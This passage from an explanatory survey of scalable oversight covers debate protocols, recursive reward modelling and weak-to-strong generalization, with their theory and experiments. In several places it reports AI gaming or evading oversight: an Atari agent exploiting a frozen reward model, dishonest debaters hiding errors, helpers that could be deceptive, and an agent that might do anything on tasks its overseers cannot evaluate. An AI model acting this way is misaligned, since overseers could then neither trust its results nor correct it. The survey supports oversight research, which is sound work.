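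The July 2026 version corrects a mistake in this definition. It limits each sub-claim's *marginal* probability of error, which is the probability for that sub-claim taken alone, instead of the *conditional* probability given what happened to the other sub-claims. The difference matters because errors can cluster.

Suppose a claim is decided by simple majority, and 66 of 99 papers support it. If each of the 66 has an independent 10% chance of being unsound, about seven will be unsound and the claim will almost certainly keep its majority. Now suppose instead that there is a 60% chance that all 66 are sound and a 40% chance that a random 17 of them are unsound. Each paper still has only about a 10% chance of being unsound, but the claim now has a 40% chance of losing its majority. The majority vote has a ρ of about 4 under the corrected definition because that definition includes cases where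 papers fail together. Chen, Li and Xun, who found and fixed the mistake, also worked on a later protocol that checks sub-claims at random.

Stability is a condition only for completeness. If Alice has a true answer but no stable argument for it, she loses, and the judge misses a correct answer but does not accept a false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* treats this as erring on the side of safety. The protocol has to reject unstable arguments because it cannot tell the true ones from the false ones.

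The soundness guarantee has several limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so in training he would have to keep adapting to her. The bound on his computing effort also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. With ten sub-claims this factor is about a billion, so Alice can split a claim into only a few at a time. The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but developers can't use the proof's method to find it, because each step requires the correct answers.

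### Checking one sub-claim at random

The later protocol, by Li and colleagues, is simpler. Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims, but now she also says which are true. Bob can then either show that the verdict depends too heavily on small errors, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick one sub-claim at random, which Alice has to defend in the same way. After a set number of rounds, the judge rules on the one small claim that remains.

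Suppose again that a majority of 99 papers decides a claim, and Alice says that 66 of them support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice must be lying about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a lie, slightly better than 1 in 4, even if he has no idea which papers she lied about.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim. One false paper among the 50 would reverse the majority. A random check would have only a 1 in 50 chance of catching it, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be certain of finding it. Under the new rules, he objects that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses even if all 50 papers are sound.

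Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims that would reverse the verdict if Alice were wrong about all of them. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that the weights in every sensitive block add to at least 1, and keeps the total weight as small as possible. That total is the fractional block sensitivity. With 66 supporting papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so Bob can give each a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 supporting papers, each needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50.

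Bob then chooses sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights. If the weights sum to ρ, his chance of choosing a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ. This is the same ρ as in the definition of stability, where a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, measured at the correct answers, is at most ρ.

Bob has at least a 1 in ρ^d chance of following the lie through all d rounds. The table compares the computing power required when every claim has 99 sub-claims and the debate has three rounds.

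| Method | Cost per round | Cost over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks, two thirds support each claim | 4 | 4³ = 64 |
| Random checks, 50 of 99 support each claim | 50 | 50³ = 125,000 |
| Examining every sub-claim | 99 | 99³ = 970,299 |

The figure of 64 means that a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. About 293 debates, each with one verdict from the judge, would raise the chance to 99%. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human verdict here, but Alice would have to write out all 970,299 of the smallest claims and Bob would have to be able to check them. The gap widens quickly as the debate gets deeper. At six rounds, the 64 becomes 4,096, while the number of smallest claims grows to about 941 billion.

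This protocol also gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate. Honesty is a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning it is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee holds in the worst case, not just on average, so with enough repetitions Bob will very probably expose a false answer to any individual question. Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together, but only Alice needs to know which sub-claims are true. She also has to find a stable way to split the problem at every level.

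### The limit for black-box verdicts

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol of this kind can do much better. They assume that an honest Bob and the judge work together, see the whole tree of sub-claims, and can ask about the smallest claims in any order. If every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, and the smallest claims are all different questions, they still need a number of verdicts proportional to ρ^d. In the example with ρ equal to 4 and three rounds, they need at least 63 verdicts to be right 99% of the time. This count includes Bob's predictions of what the judge would say, so the limit also applies to doubly-efficient debate, even though it asks the judge only once.

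The proof is based on which questions the checkers are likely to ask. If they ask too few, there is always some set of answers that they will probably never look at, and changing those answers would make the claim false.

The limit applies only if human judgement is a black box. Some results on checking computations avoid such limits by using details of how the computation works. Doing the same for human judgement would require something like reading its code. Li and colleagues consider this implausible, but leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

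*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reaches a similar limit with only one AI. In one protocol, the AI commits cryptographically to all its predictions of human verdicts, so it can't change them later, and proves that they lead to its answer. The judge then checks a random sample of the predictions. If it takes errors in more than 1% of the predictions to change the answer, a sample of 200 will miss that many errors at most about 14% of the time, and repeating the check lowers that risk. Earlier work that the paper cites proves that no efficient method of this kind can exist when the answer depends on every verdict.

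Li and colleagues show that this tolerance for errors is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. The need for stability therefore comes from trusting many human judgements after looking at only a few of them, rather than from having two debaters.

### Tasks with no stable decomposition

A task now counts as too hard if the AI can't split it into sub-claims in a stable way, unless the whole argument is short enough to write out. Debate may be able to handle an enormous review of overlapping evidence but not a much shorter argument that fails if any step is wrong. In that kind of argument, ρ equals the number of sub-claims, so random checks take no less work than examining them all.

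Counting primes, the 2018 example of debate's power, fails this test if Alice splits the range in half each time. Both subtotals must be right, so ρ is 2, which equals the number of sub-claims. This is why Bob had so little chance of reaching the false claim when he could only guess.

Redundancy can sometimes make an argument stable. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer, though this does not remove a bias that everyone asked shares. They leave to future work the question of which realistic oversight tasks are robust enough for their method.

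*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* expresses the hope that the important questions may fall into two groups. Mathematical claims depend on every step, but debaters could prove them in Lean and let a computer check the proof. Scientific claims usually rest on many noisy pieces of evidence, so debate could be used for them. But Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough. Their honest physics arguments had many steps that all mattered, which is some evidence for this view, though the arguments come from only a few questions.

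Some practical claims also fit neither group, such as the claim that a program has no fault an attacker could use. Its truth depends on how real systems behave, so a proof about the code alone may not settle it. Thousands of successful tests can support the claim, but one overlooked fault would make it false.

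## Recursive reward modelling and the claim that checking is easier than doing

In recursive reward modelling, the overseer splits up the work of evaluating a result and other AI agents do parts of it, whereas in debate the AI has to split up its own argument. Leike and colleagues call the overseer the "user" and imagine one user training a series of agents.

### Learning from judgements of results

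In reward modelling, the reward model learns what to achieve from the user's feedback, and the agent learns how to achieve it. The feedback can be just a choice between two attempts at a task. The reward model scores most of the attempts, so the user needs to judge only a small fraction of them. This matters because an agent may need weeks of play to learn a single video game.

The method depends heavily on the reward model. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari result in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The predicted reward kept rising while the real game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model scored too highly. Users can correct such errors by giving feedback during training, but only if they can see that the behaviour is bad.

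### Four meanings of "easier"

The proposal depends on the assumptions that a model can learn what users want accurately enough and that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior" (Assumption 2). Leike and colleagues give four meanings of "easier" (less labour, less effort, fewer insights or lower formal complexity) and don't choose between them, although a task can be easier to check in one sense but not another.

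Peer review shows a gap in labour between doing and checking. Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. But the reviewer is a specialist, and a layperson might be unable to review the paper even in 1,000 hours. A short proof with one brilliant idea shows a gap in insights, since many people can follow the idea who could never have thought of it. A routine proof of 1,000 pages takes few insights to write or check, but checking it is a lot of work.

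Leike and colleagues mention yes-or-no questions as one kind of exception. A bare answer gives the user nothing to evaluate, so checking it may mean answering the question again. They expect evaluation to become easier if the user also asks for an explanation. But explanations may not always help, since in OpenAI's physics debates the dishonest debaters' explanations contained errors that neither the judge nor the other debater could find. How widely Assumption 2 holds is still disputed.

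### Agents that help with the evaluation

The recursion works as follows:

1. The user trains agent A₁ on a task whose results they can judge alone.
2. A₁ helps the user evaluate the results of A₂, which is learning a harder task. A reward model learns from these assisted judgements and scores A₂.
3. A₂ helps with the evaluation of A₃, and in general Aₖ₋₁ helps with the evaluation of Aₖ.

The helper might find background information, summarise large amounts of data, examine the inner workings of Aₖ, or solve a small problem the user gives it. It doesn't have to be able to do Aₖ's task. Leike and colleagues compare the arrangement to a company in which each manager only has to evaluate the people directly below.

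Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of a language model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many of the bugs in the code. A second model could point to a line and name an input that makes it fail, and the user would only have to confirm the failure. Developers can train the second model because people can check individual bug reports without help.

Leike and colleagues give five reasons why a user might be unable to evaluate a result directly. The table matches these reasons to the senses of "hard".

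| Reason | Example | Sense of "hard" | What a helper can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very technical | Machine code | Expertise gap | Explain what the instructions do |
| Highly complex | A corporate network, a folded protein | Narrow verification gap, often with an expertise gap | Examine the parts and point to likely faults |
| High-dimensional | The millions of numbers inside a running neural network | Narrow verification gap, and an expertise gap that specialists share | Search for patterns and summarise them |
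| Delayed effects | A new gene in an ecosystem | Horizon length | Forecast the effects |
| Otherwise unfamiliar | Any field new to the user | Expertise gap | Teach the background |

Helpers are most useful when the problem is the amount of material. When the user lacks expertise, an explanation helps only if the user can tell whether it is a good one. When effects are delayed, the helper can forecast them, but the user has to evaluate the forecast without seeing whether it comes true.

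The five reasons do not include flawed judgement. The researcher Wei Dai raised this problem in the discussion under Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), the forum post that announced the paper. He argued that people's judgement may be sound only in familiar situations, and that a powerful AI could quickly make the user's surroundings unfamiliar. Leike agreed that the problem was important but said it was outside the proposal's scope. Wei Dai replied that without an account of how people's judgement fails, it is hard even to define what it means to align an agent with a user.

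### A novel and a research paper

One example in the 2018 paper is an agent that writes fantasy novels. The user would have to read a whole book to judge each attempt, so helpers summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose.

These helpers save reading time, so they widen the verification gap. They do little about an expertise gap because there was hardly one; Leike and colleagues say that most educated people could do the helpers' work. But a gripping mystery and a dull imitation of it may have the same plot summary, so the user can't learn from a summary which one is a pleasure to read. If the user favours novels that flatter their opinions, accurate reports on plot and grammar won't correct that bias.

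In the other example, an agent runs experiments and writes a research paper. A second agent reviews whether the experiments were sound, whether the text reports them accurately, and whether the results are new and interesting. The user may lack expertise, and the reviewer can supply some of it. If the reviewer objects that the paper counts the same patients twice, a user who knows no statistics can confirm this by looking at the list of patients. If the reviewer objects that the paper uses the wrong statistical model, the same user can't tell whether the objection is sound or invented. Because the reviewer learns from the user's feedback, the user also can't easily train it to make only sound objections of this kind.

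The reviewer also can't shorten the wait to see whether other laboratories get the same result. If the user is too easily impressed by surprising findings, a reviewer trained on the user's approval will probably learn to recommend them.

Early tests of AI helpers gave mixed results. Leike's essay reports that people found 50% more flaws in summaries of texts when a model wrote critiques for them. OpenAI later trained a model to find bugs in code, and it missed fewer of them. But *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that when people used the model to decide whether code was correct, their accuracy improved so little that the difference could have been noise. The accuracy result matters more for recursive reward modelling, because the agent learns from the user's verdicts.

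### The analogy with alternating quantifiers

Leike and colleagues adapt the debate proposal's comparison with complexity classes. In ordinary reward modelling, the agent proposes a behaviour x and the user accepts or rejects it. This resembles the formula ∃x φ(x), where φ is the user's evaluation. With one helper, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y φ(x, y). In the forum discussion, Leike explained that one agent proposes a plan x, the other names the largest weakness y it can find, and the user decides whether the plan is acceptable given that weakness.

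This has the same form as the debate about a smaller circuit. Suppose x is a program and y is an input that might make it fail. If the helper always finds a failing input when one exists, and it finds none for x, then x works on all inputs. Each additional helper moves the task up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, as each additional statement does in debate.

The analogy adds a reason to think that helpers can extend what a user can evaluate, as well as save time. The claim that a program never fails has no short witness that the user could check alone, but a perfect helper would let the user judge it correctly. Leike applies the same idea to AI safety research. With one helper, the user could identify research that has no flaws the user could confirm once they were pointed out. With two helpers, the user could identify research that isn't refuted by any research of that first kind.

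The analogy also depends on the helper finding the worst weakness every time. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano called the analogy loose because training doesn't produce the best possible action at each step.

Leike and colleagues also say that the widespread belief that P and NP differ supports Assumption 2, but this belief is little evidence about loosely defined tasks such as writing novels or planning company strategy. They add that nearly every formal statement mathematicians care about has a finite number of alternating quantifiers, which suggests that the method could cover a very general range of tasks. But in many of those statements x and y can be of any size, while the analogy with NP requires them to be short. No algorithm can decide all such statements, however many helpers it has.

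### Iterated amplification

Recursive reward modelling is closely related to *iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person answers a question by splitting it into subquestions and giving each one to a copy of the current AI. The AI then learns to produce the team's answers by itself, and the cycle repeats with copies of the improved AI. Leike and colleagues describe their method as a version of iterated amplification in which reward modelling replaces imitation. In their version, the user splits up the evaluation and doesn't need to know how to split up the task.

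This gives the agents more freedom. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) points out that they can consider ideas no human would produce. It also says that whether the resulting system would be aligned is a very open question, since the helpers are themselves trained with reward modelling and could turn out to be deceptive.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a person choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Data on how such a system turns out arrive only after ten years, so the person instead asks copies of an AI about costs, usefulness and risks, and combines their answers. This lets the person decide now, but they still can't see whether the decision was right until the ten years have passed.

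The method worked in experiments on five small computing problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The AI learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But a program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show that people can split messier tasks.

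### Simpler tasks and complete evaluations

For the recursion to work, each helper's task must be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. This condition can fail even when the helper's task is to report bugs. To demonstrate some bugs, the helper has to write a complicated test, and the user may need another helper to find the bugs in that test.

Leike also doesn't know how developers would tell which level a task belongs to. The agent may be better at this than they are, so it might recognise when a task is too hard for its overseers to evaluate at the current stage of training, and learn that it can do anything on such tasks.

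The evaluation must also cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether a novel copies existing books, an agent can easily pass all the other checks by copying a good one. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the evaluation and another could look for omissions. This would catch only omissions that the second agent notices and the user recognises as important. They also suggest judging the division by its real-world results, but then the user has to wait for those results.

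### Errors that build up

The remaining condition is that errors must not grow from one level to the next. Leike and colleagues leave open whether they would. They think that if developers could keep the errors within bounds, and reward modelling produced aligned agents, one could argue by induction that the whole series is aligned. Induction proves a statement for every whole number by showing that it holds for the first and that, whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The argument does not work if the step from one level to the next is only usually valid.

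As an illustration, if the evaluation at each level is right 95% of the time, errors at different levels are independent, and nobody corrects them, the chance that all ten levels are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For twenty levels it is about 36%. If errors are not independent, the figure for ten levels could range from 50%, if no two levels fail on the same case, to 95%, if every level fails on the same cases.

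*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves a similar bound for chains of reasoning steps. If the risk of failure at each step is below 1%, the risk over ten steps is below 10%, whether or not the errors are independent. The paper also shows that repeated comparisons rapidly reduce the error rate at a single step, as long as each comparison favours the better option slightly more often than chance.

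Using fewer levels isn't always safer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model a chain in which a trusted AI oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, but adding steps also makes the gap at each step smaller. They measure ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose the final AI is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, but overseeing is so much easier than evading oversight that it is worth 800 points. Their formula then gives these results:

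| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 91% | 83% |
| 5 | 98% | 88% |
| 10 | 98% | 85% |

In this model, a single step is best if overseeing is no easier than evading oversight, so the case for recursion depends on something like Assumption 2. For four test games with a 400-point gap in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate success rates between 9.4% and 51.7%. The highest figure is for debate, where a judge who guesses is right half the time. The researchers measured only single steps and warn that on real tasks, links between steps could make errors compound or shrink.

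In the experiments on iterated amplification, errors carried over. The team's accuracy at each depth was slightly lower than the AI's accuracy one depth below, because the team needed several correct answers from the AI. The loss was small enough that the AI still learned the tasks.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether evaluation gets easier at higher levels of critique. Some people answered multiple-choice questions, others critiqued pairs of answers, others critiqued pairs of critiques, and so on. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the first answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% at the next level. The last rise was a difference of two questions out of 64. Some of the overall gain came from the extra work behind each verdict, since a majority vote among first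 answers reached 86% with the same total effort.

The results were weaker when AI models produced the answers and critiques. People's accuracy fell between the second and third rounds of critique in three of four comparisons. When models judged their own work, further rounds mostly didn't improve on the first answers. If both answers were wrong, Qwen2.5 14B found the right answer only about 1% of the time, and more rounds made almost no difference. This was a small model from 2024, and stronger ones may do better, but the result shows how a shared mistake can pass through every level.

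Training can make such mistakes worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an AI agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses. The evaluation data wrongly marked this as a fault, so an automatic optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that recursive self-evaluation needs evidence independent of both the agent and its judge. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains a model to split up tasks, solve them and write its own marking criteria, and uses verified outcomes as independent evidence to test those criteria. Users who turn to recursive reward modelling because they can't verify the outcome don't have this check. They could train their helpers on tasks with verifiable outcomes, but would then have to rely on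 the helpers' skill carrying over to tasks whose outcomes can't be verified.

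## Weak-to-strong generalization and the claim that the strong model already knows

Debate and recursive reward modelling are meant to make the overseer's verdicts more accurate. Weak-to-strong generalization instead relies on the model to do better than the verdicts it is trained on, many of which will be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues proposed this approach at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They argue that a large language model has already picked up most of the relevant abilities in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text, so the overseer doesn't have to teach the task and only needs to "elicit what the strong model already knows".

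The main example in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" is a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No person could reliably tell whether the code is safe to run or does what the user intended. But a model that can write such code probably also has the information needed to judge it. If so, a person's imperfect labels might be enough to elicit that judgement.

Burns and colleagues point out that other oversight methods usually rely on the structure of the task, such as whether people can split it up or whether checking is easier than doing. Their method needs neither, so it might work on tasks that have no stable decomposition. But it can only draw out abilities that the model already has. If no model can count the primes below a thousand-digit number, no labels will elicit the count, however accurate they are.

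### Three training runs

The researchers had no model more capable than people, so they put a small model in the human's place. For each task, they did the following:

1. They trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels and measured its accuracy.
2. The weak supervisor labelled new examples, and they trained a large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*, which they treat as a measure of everything the large model knows about the task.

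The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three results:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%. The PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, so the student has recovered half the gap. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

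PGR doesn't measure the student's absolute accuracy. In this example, a student with a perfect PGR would still be wrong 20% of the time. Researchers also need correct labels to calculate PGR, both to train the ceiling model and to measure all three accuracies.

### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They tested the models on three kinds of task. The first was answering yes-or-no questions, which the researchers made from 22 language datasets covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and science. The second was finding the best move in chess puzzles. The third was reward modelling, in which the model had to predict which of two ChatGPT replies a person had preferred.

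| Task | PGR from training on weak labels alone | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | About half when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 | A confidence loss raised it to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Training a series of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added about 10–20 points |

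The students almost always outperformed their supervisors, but none of the improvements worked on all three kinds of task. The weak result for reward modelling matters most for oversight, because developers use reward modelling to teach a system what people want. The researchers concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to models more capable than people.

The *confidence loss* reinforces the student's confident answers, even when they contradict the supervisor's label. Suppose the supervisor gives a 30% chance that the answer is "yes" and the student gives 90%. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 30%. The confidence loss first rounds the student's 90% up to 100%, then takes a weighted average of that and the supervisor's 30%. With the weight used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 100% = 82.5%.

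Training the student partly on its own rounded answers helps if it is usually right when it is confident, but can also entrench its mistakes. The method sets the cut-off for rounding so that half the answers in each batch count as "yes". This suited the language datasets, which the researchers had balanced evenly between "yes" and "no", but they say it is only practical for questions with a few possible answers.

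Some of the experiments tested more directly whether the student already had the knowledge. On a subset of the language tasks, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the large model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time, while the large model itself reached 82% when all of it was trained on correct labels. When the researchers first trained the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Training on weak labels had made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, which supports the idea that these labels draw out knowledge the model already has.

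On many language tasks, the largest models also did about as well after seeing five correct examples in a prompt as they did after full training. This again suggests that they already had the knowledge. It also suggests that these tasks were unusually favourable to the method, since the knowledge was so easy to draw out.

### A less capable supervisor

In these experiments, a task is "hard" if the supervisor is less capable than the student and therefore often gets it wrong. This sense of "hard" is closest to an expertise gap, which the researchers varied by changing the sizes of the two models.

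The experiments did not vary the other kinds of difficulty in a controlled way. Every answer was a single word, a choice or a chess move, so no task took long and no outcome was delayed. The experiments did not compare tasks that are easy to check with tasks that are not, and the researchers had the answers to all of them. Chess puzzles take computation because they require looking ahead, but the main experiments did not separate puzzles by how much computation they need.

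The million-line program is long, its faults may stay hidden for years, and nobody has correct answers to check it against. The experiments leave out these difficulties. A high PGR on short questions is evidence that a model can outperform a less knowledgeable supervisor, but it is much weaker evidence about a task like this.

### Random and systematic errors

The 2018 debate paper seems to rule out much of what Burns and colleagues found. Irving and colleagues place learning from labels at the bottom of their scale of training methods, and say that a model trained this way cannot go beyond its training data "except by removing unsystematic errors". Training can average out random errors in the labels, but not an error that every labeller makes.

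The weak supervisors' errors were not random in this sense, since a model repeats its mistake whenever it sees the same question, but their students still outperformed them. Irving and colleagues, however, were describing a model with enough capacity and training data to fit any set of labels. Burns and colleagues agree that with unlimited data, a student trained only to match its supervisor should copy it perfectly and have a PGR of zero. The students in their experiments had limited data, and pretraining had already made them favour certain answers.

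Even so, the students started to copy their supervisors' mistakes. Where the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the examples. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that point requires correct labels.

To see which mistakes a student copies, the researchers compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. In one experiment, the student was a simple classifier using the internal features of a GPT-4-family model, and the supervisor used only some of the same features. The student could reproduce all the supervisor's mistakes and was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced these mistakes with random ones, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When they added random mistakes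 to the supervisor's own, the student did not reproduce the random ones and was about as accurate as the original supervisor.

Irving and colleagues' remark predicts this last result, so the remark still holds if "unsystematic" means that the student cannot easily reproduce the errors. A weak model's mistakes may follow strict rules and still be effectively noise for a stronger model that represents the question differently.

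### When a student corrects its teacher

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) proves that a student corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making errors elsewhere. One of its examples is a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can learn this rule exactly, including its mistakes, but one that starts from a good representation of whole sentences does better than the rule.

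Suppose ten reviews all complain about a waste of time. The rule labels seven of them negative and wrongly labels three positive because they say "an incredible waste of time". A student that treats similar sentences alike must give all ten the same label, and it matches more of the rule's labels by calling them all negative, which corrects the three mistakes. If the rule had been wrong about seven of the ten, the same student would have mislabelled the other three too. The theorem therefore requires most wrongly labelled examples to have many correctly labelled neighbours.

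For simple students that can only take weighted sums of fixed features, Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula. The student inherits in full any part of the teacher's error that it can represent, and filters out the rest:

student's error = error with perfect labels + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent

Suppose the teacher's squared error of 5 is the sum of two parts, 4 and 1, and the student would have an error of 2 even with perfect labels. If the student can represent only the smaller part, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the teacher's. If it can represent only the larger part, its error is 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher. The teacher's accuracy is the same in both cases, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing a teacher.

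Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data can't show which case applies. They construct two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical, but one of the students does better than its teacher in one situation and worse in the other. Any method that uses no correct labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations. A limited number of correct labels can show which case applies, and the number needed to choose between teachers depends on how many teachers there are rather than on the size of the student.

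This makes the method more useful for some kinds of difficulty than for others. If the problem is an expertise gap, developers can pay an expert to provide some correct labels. They can't do this if the result will take decades to appear or if the experts share a mistaken judgement.

Several papers find that training a student on its teacher's labels for too long can hurt the student. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the student's improvement over the teacher is at most a constant times the square root of its disagreement with the teacher. Training reduces that disagreement, so training for long enough removes the possibility of improvement. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses small neural networks with plenty of data and finds that the student corrects the teacher's labels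 early in training, but further training can then make it worse.

The same applies to the number of labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a teacher and a student that are the same kind of linear model. The student does better than the teacher only if the number of labels is within a certain range. With too few labels, the student learns too little about the task, and with too many, it copies the teacher's noise. They cite experiments on language models in which adding labels from a weaker teacher eventually removed the benefit. An overseer with a larger budget for labels could therefore end up with a worse student.

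In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study networks in which only the last layer learns. In some of them, the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. In others, the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds another limit in linear models. The student can filter out the teacher's random variation, but it doesn't learn any part of the task that the teacher can't represent, even if it is able to.

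Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the most direct proof that weak labels can draw out knowledge the strong model already has. They model a task as a direction in a high-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a much smaller space of s dimensions that contains the right direction, but the strong model still has to find it. If the weak model is good enough, the strong model needs a number of training examples roughly proportional to s^(3/2), however large the full space is. For s = 100, that is on the order of 1,000.

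This gives "already knows" the precise meaning that the model knows where to look for the direction. But the proof assumes this and does not show that it is true of real models. The proof also guarantees only that the strong model finds the direction about as accurately as the weak one, so it does more to explain why the strong model learns quickly than why it outperforms the weak one.

### Human mistakes and human text

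Burns and colleagues name two main ways in which their experiments differ from a setting where people supervise a more capable AI. Both differences could make the results look better than they should.

Future models may find it easy to imitate human errors. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. But nobody had trained those students to predict what a small language model would say, whereas language models are pretrained to predict what people write. A future model trained on human labels could therefore learn to give the answer a person would give, including the person's mistakes, because this would match the labels better than the truth does.

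The researchers tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict ("I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect") to every question, so the student could match every label by repeating the verdict. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss it fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although the method still helped on a few tasks. Real models would have to work out what a person would say rather than read it in the question, so they may not do as badly. But the experiment shows that the students' success depended heavily on how difficult their supervisors were to imitate.

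This is especially worrying where people's errors follow a pattern, as they may when people judge research. The researchers suggest checking with human labels, for example by asking eight- or nine-year-olds to supervise the strongest models. The children would make human mistakes, and adults would still know the right answers.

The other difference is *pretraining leakage*. The GPT-4-family models had probably read questions very similar to those in the science dataset, along with people's answers. The weak labels may only have had to draw out answers the student had already seen. A model could not have learned superhuman abilities by reading human answers, and those abilities might be harder to draw out.

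To test this, the researchers used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise student models that had learned from unlabelled pictures. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the larger student 64.2%, and the same student trained with correct labels 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 0.415. The student outperformed its supervisor even though it had seen no image labels in pretraining, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the worry. But people can recognise the objects in photographs, so the test does not show that the method can draw out knowledge that no person has.

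### Better scores, and what they measure

By 2026, researchers had nearly closed the gap on some tasks. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity, whether each of the teacher's labels is correct, and discards those that are probably wrong. On general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the remaining labels did as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. The problem then becomes knowing when the teacher is wrong. This approach is promising when the supervisor lacks expertise, but the network needs examples of errors to learn from, and these are hard to collect if nobody recognises them.

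The phrase "weak-to-strong" is also used for a different problem. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, then used it to improve a larger one. The larger model initially scored 56.7% on a competition test, and the trained small model scored 51.3%. Training the larger model to imitate the small one lowered its score to about 50%. They instead measured how training had changed the probabilities the small model gave to possible next words, and rewarded the larger model for shifting in the same direction, which raised its score to 63.1%.

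That method saves computing power by doing the trial and error in a small model. It doesn't address wrong labels, since the original training signal came from correct answers. The failure of plain imitation is more relevant to oversight because it shows that a weaker teacher can make a capable student worse.

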